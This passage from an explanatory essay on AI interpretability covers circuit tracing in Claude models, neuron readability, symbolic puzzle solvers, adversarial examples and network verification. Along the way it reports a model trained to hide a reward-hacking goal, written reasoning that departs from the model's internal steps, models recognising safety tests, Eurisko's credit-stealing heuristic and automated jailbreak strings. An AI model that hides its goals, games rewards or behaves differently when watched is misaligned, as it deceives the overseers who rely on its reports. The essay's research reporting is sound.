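| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The output was no longer a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones | The output became "Sacramento" |

The last result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorized a sentence about Dallas, because then there would be no Texas step to replace. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the circuit.

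More surprisingly, other graphs showed that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, even though it produces one word at a time. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then injected a planned word into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder didn't capture the plan.

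In a case closer to a safety audit, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this goal. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of the short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The hidden goal made the model add unrequested verses to its poems. In one example, suppressing the features for the biases cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor of an ordinary model would not.

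### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are the successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a more readable replacement model gave the same next word as the original, a small language model with 18 layers. Without the corrections, their best replacement matched the original on 50% of prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they left out prompts where the original was more than 80% confident, but the replacement is still far from a full explanation of the original.

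Another limitation of freezing attention is that the graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. In one experiment, the researchers hid a forbidden word in the first letters of other words and asked for instructions. Haiku spelled the word out, began to comply, and refused only at the start of the next sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off with attention frozen, Haiku still refused, in slightly different words, but when they let attention adjust, it carried on complying. The features' important effect was therefore on attention, which the graph leaves out.

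A transcoder can also match a network's output without reproducing the steps that led to it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical network whose workings were already known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the network's behavior. The sparsity penalty encouraged this, presumably because each intermediate feature adds to the penalty. This error doesn't undermine the Dallas result, because it removes intermediate steps and the researchers found one. The error is more worrying for audits, because it could hide an intermediate step such as "this is probably a test", which an auditor would want to see.

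For some practical jobs, much simpler tools do as well or better. A linear probe is essentially a single unit of the kind Rosenblatt trained, except that its inputs are a large network's activations. Researchers give it labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and it learns a direction that separates them. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods. Astral Codex Ten reports more broadly that feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

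This is a strong objection to using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but they can also be used for discovery. A probe finds only what somebody has already thought of and collected examples for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that a method with fewer assumptions can reveal things nobody would have guessed, such as the planned rhymes.

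### Models' explanations of themselves

Unlike MYCIN, a language model can't reliably explain how it reached an answer, so researchers can't just ask it, which would be much easier. Lindsey and colleagues showed this with the sum 36 + 59. In Haiku's graph, one path estimated that the total was near 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

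Nothing suggests that Haiku's explanation was a lie. Haiku learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add through separate adjustments to its weights. Nothing in particular about its training would have made its explanations match its method.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can be misleading in the same way. Haiku cannot directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one test, the researchers asked it to multiply this cosine by 5 and mentioned that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a problem Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the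 final answer.

The researchers chose these artificial examples because they suspected what they would find. The examples show that a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal steps, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued that the idea had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reexamines the neuron for cats and cars and concludes that it detects a V shape, which both have. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one thing and gradually branched out to related ones. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

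In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole seems to be one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. If neurons are as interpretable as the new estimates suggest, researchers can study a network directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle it.

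The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Cammarata says that the exact figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single job. A clever person can find a common theme in almost any collection of examples, so a better test is whether a label predicts when the neuron will be active on new text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire's automatically written labels do predict this. The post also mentions a result that doesn't depend on labels. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

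The dispute is hard to settle because researchers have no agreed list of features to count. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on which features are on the list and how accurately one has to recover them. It also cites an experiment in which removing a single context-tracking neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Larger networks apparently spread such information over more neurons. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because each of those neurons may still have one clear job. But someone who finds one neuron for a concept has found only a small part of what the network does with that concept.

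*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, ran a more practical test on neurons picked out by the text that activates them and their effect on the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that other researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which tests of the model's answers alone could easily have missed. So neurons are a useful place to start and take little effort to use, whatever the truth about superposition.

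### Turning activations into text

Another recent approach skips the labeling of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that uses English text as its code. One model describes an activation vector in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

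Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the rate of test recognition in such descriptions exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's rate of mentioning it stayed near zero in most of them. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere.

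The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but they could contain details that have no counterpart in the activations. Training checks whether the text is useful for rebuilding the vector, not whether every statement in it is true. Researchers therefore need to test important descriptions by other means, as they do with attribution graphs.

### The laboratories' assessments

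The circuit methods have spread well beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire. But the largest teams have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

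Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has proved tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models.

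The work is urgent partly because written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also need to explain past incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers, and the explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

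Goodfire is more hopeful about understanding whole networks and will soon have a chance to try its methods on unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company and analyze its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If an auditor uses them to find a hidden goal and can change the model's behavior by suppressing it, that is good evidence the goal is real. But as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method may well have missed the part that mattered.

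## Whether a capable AI could be built that is easier to read

Since the tools for reading trained networks miss so much, it might be better to build an AI that people can read from the start. Yudkowsky is well known for this hope. He and others call the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights "giant inscrutable matrices". As 1a3orn (2023) points out in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, they have often implied that researchers should look for a different kind of AI because nobody can read these matrices. The pseudonymous 1a3orn is one of several critics who think a much more readable alternative probably doesn't exist.

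### The case for design

The best argument for Yudkowsky's side resembles a rule of thumb from computer security: programmers get a secure program by restricting how they write it, not by writing it in any way that works and securing it later. Proving things about a program can be fairly easy if it is written in a clean formal language with simple patterns, but it can be hopeless if the program comes from an unknown process, even when the program is tiny. For example, a tiny program could take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove it for more than eighty years. Training could fill a network with procedures like this one, whereas a careful engineer would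 leave them out.

On this view, the AI could have one part that turns observations into beliefs in a known format, another that chooses actions, and a third that scores the results against a stated goal. Nobody would have to type in every fact about the world, and people would understand how the parts work even if they never read all the beliefs. Readers have had to piece this view together, and several of Yudkowsky's critics say they aren't sure what alternative he has in mind.

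Alex Flint's *Search versus design* explains more fully why the method of construction matters. Suppose you need a program to sort lists of whole numbers, and a single mistake would kill people. You could train a neural network on unlimited examples, and it might pass every test. But your tests would always have a longest list and a largest number, and you would have no good reason to trust the network beyond them. With a sorting program written in Python, you could check each piece and then argue that the whole program works for any list.

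Flint calls training a kind of "search", in which a computer tries many possible systems, scores them and keeps moving toward better scores. In "design", people alternate between building something and reorganizing it into parts that they can describe simply. Flint calls a part together with its simple and accurate description an "abstraction layer". For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking about rows and tables, without knowing where each bit is stored in the computer's memory. A car is made of such parts at every level, but a tree isn't, and biologists are still working out how trees function after centuries of study.

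Search selects systems by their score, whether they are messy or tidy, so it does not favor parts like these. Most valid Python programs are too tangled for any software company to accept, and Flint expects most possible networks to be similarly tangled. Even if training started with a tidy network, the next adjustment would probably make it less tidy.

This explains why trained networks are hard to read, although it is a little too pessimistic about them, since the DISCOVER experiments found orderly structure that nobody had asked for. It doesn't show that design can do the same jobs. Flint says that nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, while training one is easy. He proposes automating design so that it can use large amounts of computing power, as search does. He agrees with Rudin that people should build readable models, but thinks she relies too much on making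 them small. People can understand a hammer by looking at it but need a manual for a 3D printer, and Flint would accept a complicated AI if its builders also produced an accurate manual for it.

### Whether the matrices are to blame

1a3orn replies that language models are hard to interpret because of what they learn, not because they are neural networks. Networks form representations that suit their subject matter. An image classifier, for example, builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. A language model has to deal with everything people write about, including events that never happened or couldn't happen. Any other kind of model that predicted text equally well would also need to contain an understanding of the whole world, so 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that it too would be very hard to interpret at first.

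This prediction is plausible, but even if two models were both very hard to interpret at first, as 1a3orn predicts, one could still be much easier than the other. The complexity of the world sets a minimum on how much a capable AI has to contain, but how easily people can find and understand a particular item also depends on how the AI stores it. An encyclopedia with an index is much easier to use than a copy with its pages shuffled and its words in code, although both contain the same information.

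He also compares matrices with other designs that are known to work, such as brains. Brain cells fire at different times, and the timing changes the connections between them. An artificial system that worked this way would be "asynchronous", meaning that its units would not all update in step, and such systems are nearly always harder to follow. If its weights were physical properties of artificial cells instead of numbers in a file, even measuring the strength of one connection could be a major task. With matrices, researchers can copy the system, stop the computation at any point, read every number exactly and change whatever they like. They relied on this when they suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and watched the answer change.

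Matrices are easier to read than brains, which is a good reason not to hope that more brain-like hardware will be easier to read. But this doesn't show that nothing could be easier to read than matrices, unless all intelligence has to come from large numbers of simple connected units. 1a3orn thinks this is likely. Distantly related animals all became clever by adding more such units, either with bigger heads or, in flying animals, with smaller and more tightly packed neurons. Programmers spent decades building specialized systems for vision and translation, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years.

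The animals are weak evidence, because evolution is a search in Flint's sense. It didn't select for brains that people could read, so it would probably have missed readable designs even if they existed. The decades of failure by human programmers are better evidence, since the programmers were trying to design systems. But they wrote nearly everything by hand, so their failure is weaker evidence about Flint's automated design.

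### Names, facts and goals

Another reply, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth made in 2022, is that models based on logic or probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks, because their variables also have to match things in the world. As with "fever" in the clinic's rules, calling a variable in a Bayesian network "rain" doesn't guarantee that it follows actual rain. If the program had learned its variables from data, they would have no names, and somebody would have to work out what each one stood for, much as researchers now label the features from a sparse autoencoder.

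Wentworth is right that a formal notation doesn't give its symbols a meaning. But once someone has worked out what variable 4,817 represents, a Bayesian network shows directly which other variables it depends on and how strongly. In a language model, researchers have to reconstruct these connections too. So a learned symbolic model could be easier to read than a neural network, though still very hard.

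Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, combined the problems of size and labeling in a dilemma. He stated it in a comment on an essay by Cole Wyeth, *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). Consider the fact that tires are usually black, and ask whether the AI's programmers wrote it into the source code:

- If they did, they must also have written in an enormous number of other facts. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic, and that the code would be horribly complicated if anyone managed it. Cyc is the closest anybody has come.
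- If they didn't, the code must describe a learning algorithm that finds out about tires for itself. That algorithm may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky counts as inscrutable.

The first half of the dilemma is not quite decisive, because people do write very large models that remain readable in parts. The game engine Unity models how physical objects behave, and Pixar's RenderMan models how light behaves. People can work on a piece of either without understanding the whole. But physics and optics are unusually regular. It is much harder to write down what clothes people consider acceptable at different times of year, or how a mathematician senses which inequality might help with a problem.

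The second half leaves out a possible middle course, in which a learning algorithm stores what it learns as short programs in a known format instead of spreading it over millions of weights. Researchers have built systems like this for small tasks such as recognizing handwritten characters. Byrnes accepts that this approach would probably be easier to read than deep learning. But he worries that a model of the whole world might be a billion times larger than a model of handwriting, and that nobody knows how to attach accurate English labels to everything in it. He therefore expects both kinds of system to be very hard to read by the time they reach human-level intelligence, and neural networks to be the harder of the two.

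For safety, though, people may not need to read the facts about tires. They mostly want to know what the AI is trying to do. If it kept its goals separate from its knowledge, only the goals would need to be readable. This is probably the most useful version of Yudkowsky's hope, since a goal can be far smaller than a model of the world. But most goals worth having refer to that model. To understand the goal "keep the patients healthy," somebody would still have to read the parts of the AI's knowledge that determine what it counts as a patient and as healthy.

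### Whether clean learners stay clean

In his essay, Wyeth says he thinks a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that once it was running, it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He calls his argument intuitive speculation, with some mathematics behind it.

The most important piece of mathematics is a theorem by Shane Legg, who showed that a program able to learn every pattern up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Here the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The basic reasoning is short:

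1. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and let its length be L.
2. Write a second program that runs the predictor at every step and then outputs the opposite digit. This needs only a few extra lines, so its length is L + c, where c is a small fixed number.
3. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it can never learn the sequence.
4. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have L + c greater than n. In other words, its length must be more than n − c.

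For example, a very simple predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The second program then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is obvious, but the predictor is always wrong. A longer predictor could also check for alternating digits, but some slightly more complex sequence would defeat it.

The theorem shows that no short program can learn everything. Its measure of complexity is length, so it doesn't rule out a long program that people can read, as they can a well-organized encyclopedia. The proof also uses a sequence constructed to make one particular predictor fail, and real-world data isn't constructed that way.

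Wyeth next argues that if understanding something means compressing it, a mind that understood a great deal would look like noise from the outside. A file that is as short as possible looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow someone to shorten it further. This is true of perfect compression, but no actual AI compresses perfectly, and designers could accept a longer program that people can follow. Programmers already do this when they add comments that the computer ignores.

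He also cites Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems, any program can be replaced by a much faster one. In one reader's sketch of the proof, the faster programs save time by storing answers that the slower ones calculate. This fits Wyeth's idea that systems get more complicated as they improve, but the problems in the theorem are artificial, and it is hard to know whether intelligence resembles them.

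None of this proves that a clean learner has to become unreadable. Wyeth is more convincing about safety. The first stage of training a language model already has a simple goal, to assign a high probability to the next word. Knowing that goal isn't enough to predict what the finished model will try to do, because training may produce a system that pursues something else internally. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have this problem too. He still thinks a deeper theory would help, because researchers could choose more wisely what a system optimizes. One of his readers warned that understanding a design often just means knowing how the AI will kill you, but also said that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For instance, if an AI has a firm limit on how good or bad it considers any outcome, nobody can manipulate it with a tiny chance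 of an astronomically large reward.

### What successful interpretation would produce

1a3orn is hopeful about reading networks, which makes his position harder to defend. He compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, shortly before Kepler used them to find his laws. He also lists early successes, such as researchers editing a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Another group studied a network that steered a mouse through a maze toward cheese. By changing its activations, they mostly stopped it from seeking the cheese, using the first method they tried on the first network they looked at.

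Flint uses the sorting example to describe what would happen if this work succeeded completely. An engineer would watch numbers pass through the network, write pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for what each piece did, and combine the fragments until they described the whole network. If the description were complete and accurate, somebody could turn it into a readable program that was just as capable, and run it instead of the network. So anyone who believes that researchers can fully interpret a capable network must also believe that a readable and capable AI is possible.

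1a3orn can answer that he means something less complete. Researchers can change where a model places the Eiffel Tower without understanding the rest of the model, and such an edit doesn't make the system readable. The full translation might also run to billions of lines. A person could understand each line and follow one decision through the program, but nobody could foresee what the whole program would do. Current methods are nowhere near producing even that translation. The argument shows that opacity isn't inevitable if interpretation can succeed, but it offers no way to get the readable program without training the network and then decoding it.

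### AlexNot, a readable program that solves puzzles

Most of this debate has been about systems that don't exist. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that Case and Danger (2026) built to see how far symbolic methods can go today. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to move objects as if they were falling, or to remove everything except the largest shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write the rules in beforehand.

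AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with many candidate programs and runs an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the more promising ones. Handwritten pattern detectors guide the search, using basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. A good candidate is short and makes few mistakes. A rule like "everything falls to the bottom" takes much less space than a list of every colored square, so compression here produces something a person can read. Wyeth's point about noise applies only when there is no pattern left to remove.

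AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger call this "on par" with the top three entries in the 2025 ARC Prize, an annual contest for solving ARC puzzles. That description is generous, because those entries scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so AlexNot beat only the third, and the contest used private puzzles that the entrants had never seen. AlexNot is much cheaper, however. A dollar pays for more than 28,000 puzzles with AlexNot, compared with about five at the contest's figure of about $0.20 per puzzle.

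Scores rose sharply during 2026. The Fields Model Initiative in Vienna won that year's contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Four teams passed 85%. General-purpose language models had reached similar scores earlier. In July, Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's model scored above 90%, at what he called a negligible cost per task.

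It is fairer to compare AlexNot with small networks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC puzzles and solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions another of about the same size that scored 35.69%. These results come from several different sets of puzzles, so small gaps between them mean little:

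| System | What it is | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program, no neural network | 13.33% |
| Cognizant's model | Small network trained only on ARC puzzles | about 17% |
| NVARC | Neural system, winner in 2025 | 24.03% |
| AlexNot joined to NVARC | Hybrid system | 31.53% |
| Network reported by Faisal | Small network trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| GPT-5.6 | General-purpose language model | above 90% |
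| Fields Model | Winner in 2026 | 91.25% |

AlexNot shows that a program can solve some unfamiliar problems by reasoning that people can read in full. It doesn't answer 1a3orn or Byrnes, because ARC puzzles leave out almost everything they were worried about. A solver needs a few basic ideas about shapes and numbers, but no facts about things like tires. Readable systems should have their best chance of matching networks on these puzzles, yet the best systems of 2026 score almost seven times as high as AlexNot. Two people built it and ran it for about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, so others could probably improve it a good deal. But the gap suggests that the complexity of the world isn't the only obstacle, and that finding the right program is hard even when that program would be short.

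Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they consider the hybrid result evidence that the two approaches work better together. AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. The improvement may be smaller than the jump from 24.03% to 31.53%, since the two scores may not come from the same puzzles. The hybrid is only partly readable, because nobody can follow the reasoning behind NVARC's answers as they can with AlexNot's. Case and Danger also sketch ways for language models to convert themselves into hybrids, which would be a form of the automated design that Flint wanted.

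Something like this has already begun, though nobody planned a readable AI. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, puts the solver into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model turned these games into compact symbolic models. The AI wrote each game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for such models for almost a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and said this left him less confident about what it can do and what risks it may bring.

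His complaint is important because being able to read an AI's notes doesn't make the AI itself readable. When Astra could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, it scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting. It scored 98.6% when the test software also condensed long sessions and preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, which people can't inspect. Some of that gain may come from better memory, but the notes evidently left out a lot that Astra was using.

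## Predicting and proving what each kind of system will do

Being able to read an AI only partly solves the problem of predicting what it will do, because even a program that people can read from end to end may surprise them when it runs.

### Why readable code can still be unpredictable

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short:

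1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, called Halts.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, whose input is the text of any program P. Contrary uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halts answers "it stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts answers "it loops", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

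Legg's theorem about predictors uses the same trick of doing the opposite of whatever the other program expects.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to nearly everything people might want to know about a program's behavior. Suppose a hospital wants a checker that can read any program and determine whether it will ever order penicillin. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then orders penicillin. The new program orders penicillin exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument holds however clearly P is written, and it works for any property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

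Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still handle many programs if it may return "don't know" for the others, and programmers can help by writing code simple enough to check. The clinic's four rules always stop, because each can add only one conclusion. XCON's rules had no such limit. With enough memory, rules that can change earlier results can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

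A neural network built from ReLUs has the advantage that a single pass through it always finishes, because it is a fixed number of additions and multiplications. A computer with unlimited time could settle any precise question about the range of the network's outputs, though the time needed may be impractically long. The advantage disappears when a language model reads its own output, keeps notes and runs programs over an unlimited number of steps.

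Eurisko, the program Lenat wrote before Cyc, surprised its makers even though they could read its rules. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, could create new heuristics and change old ones. Each had a worth score that rose when the heuristic contributed to a discovery, and Eurisko used high-scoring heuristics more. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller with a fleet he had used Eurisko to design, and he won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

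In a 1983 article about Eurisko, Lenat described a new heuristic whose worth rose almost to the maximum. His team couldn't see why it was so valuable until they watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It got credit without doing any useful work. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could also change the code of any safeguard, so Lenat's team finally moved a small part of the program to where the heuristics couldn't change it. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had created, and luckily it was one of the first to be deleted.

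Lenat's team could read the heuristic and see exactly what it did once they had found it, but readability didn't let them foresee the problem. They wanted to reward heuristics that led to discoveries, but their program rewarded heuristics whose names were on a list. Researchers now call exploiting this kind of gap reward hacking, and neural networks that learn from a reward function do it too.

### Small changes with large effects

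Neural networks can also fail in a way that hand-written rules rarely do. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny change to every pixel.

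Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the sum by only 0.001. But an attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the sum moves by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

which may be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.03. This is why a network can pass many tests on noisy pictures and still be easy to fool. Attackers can find the right direction with backpropagation, by working out how the error depends on each input instead of each weight.

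A tiny change in the input can also flip a rule's answer. If a clinic defines fever as 38.0 degrees or more, a patient at 37.99 doesn't have one. But anyone can read where that boundary is, so a doctor can take extra care near it. An image classifier's boundaries lie close to ordinary photographs, and nobody has written down which small changes would cross them.

Defenses against adversarial examples have often failed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine recent defenses and found that seven worked mainly by making it hard to compute the derivatives that attackers use. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find odd strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. Strings found on open models often worked on commercial ones too.

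### Checking a network on every input

Testing can find adversarial examples, but it can't establish that there are none. For that, somebody has to prove something about every input in a region at once. Take a ReLU unit that computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and suppose that x₁ may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest possible difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. So h lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and two subtractions were enough to prove it. This is an interval bound. A computer can pass such bounds from layer to layer until it has limits on the network's final outputs. If the score for "panda" stays above every other score, the region contains no adversarial example.

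The method is fast but often too cautious. Suppose the output unit computes y = x₁ − h. In this region h = x₁ − x₂, so y equals x₂ and lies between 0.1 and 0.3. But the interval method treats x₁ and h as if they vary independently, so it gives y a range from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the requirement is that y must never be negative, the method can't prove it, even though it is true. The method never proves anything false, but its intervals tend to widen with every layer, and for a deep network they may be too wide to be useful.

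An exact check has to keep track of which units are on. If x₂ can instead be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the unit is on for some inputs and off for others. It outputs x₁ − x₂ when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the checker can handle the two cases separately. A second undecided unit doubles the number of cases to four. With n such units there can be up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

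In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that there is probably no quick way around this in general. They showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

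1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A network can use one unit of this kind for each condition in a puzzle, with 1 − a wherever the condition needs "not a", and then add up the results. The total can reach the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution.

Symbolic AI has the same difficulty, because these puzzles are sets of logical statements. Deciding whether all the statements in such a set can be true together was the first problem proved NP-complete. The clinic's rules avoid this difficulty only because each rule is restricted to a list of conditions that leads to a single conclusion.

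NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the checker that Katz and colleagues built often did much better. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, temporarily letting units violate their on-off rule as it adjusts the numbers. It splits the problem into two cases only if repeated attempts to repair the same unit fail. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a system under development to prevent collisions between unmanned aircraft. Engineers had compressed the system's huge table of advice into 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the networks they checked never advise that there is no conflict. They also found an input that made a network break another requirement.

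Verifiers have since become much more powerful. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, combines improved bounds with splitting into cases and can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. That is roughly the practical limit in 2026, and each proof covers only small changes to one picture. The largest language models are about a million times bigger. Verification also requires a precise condition, such as "no pixel changes by more than 1%", and nobody has an equally precise one for "the reply is honest".

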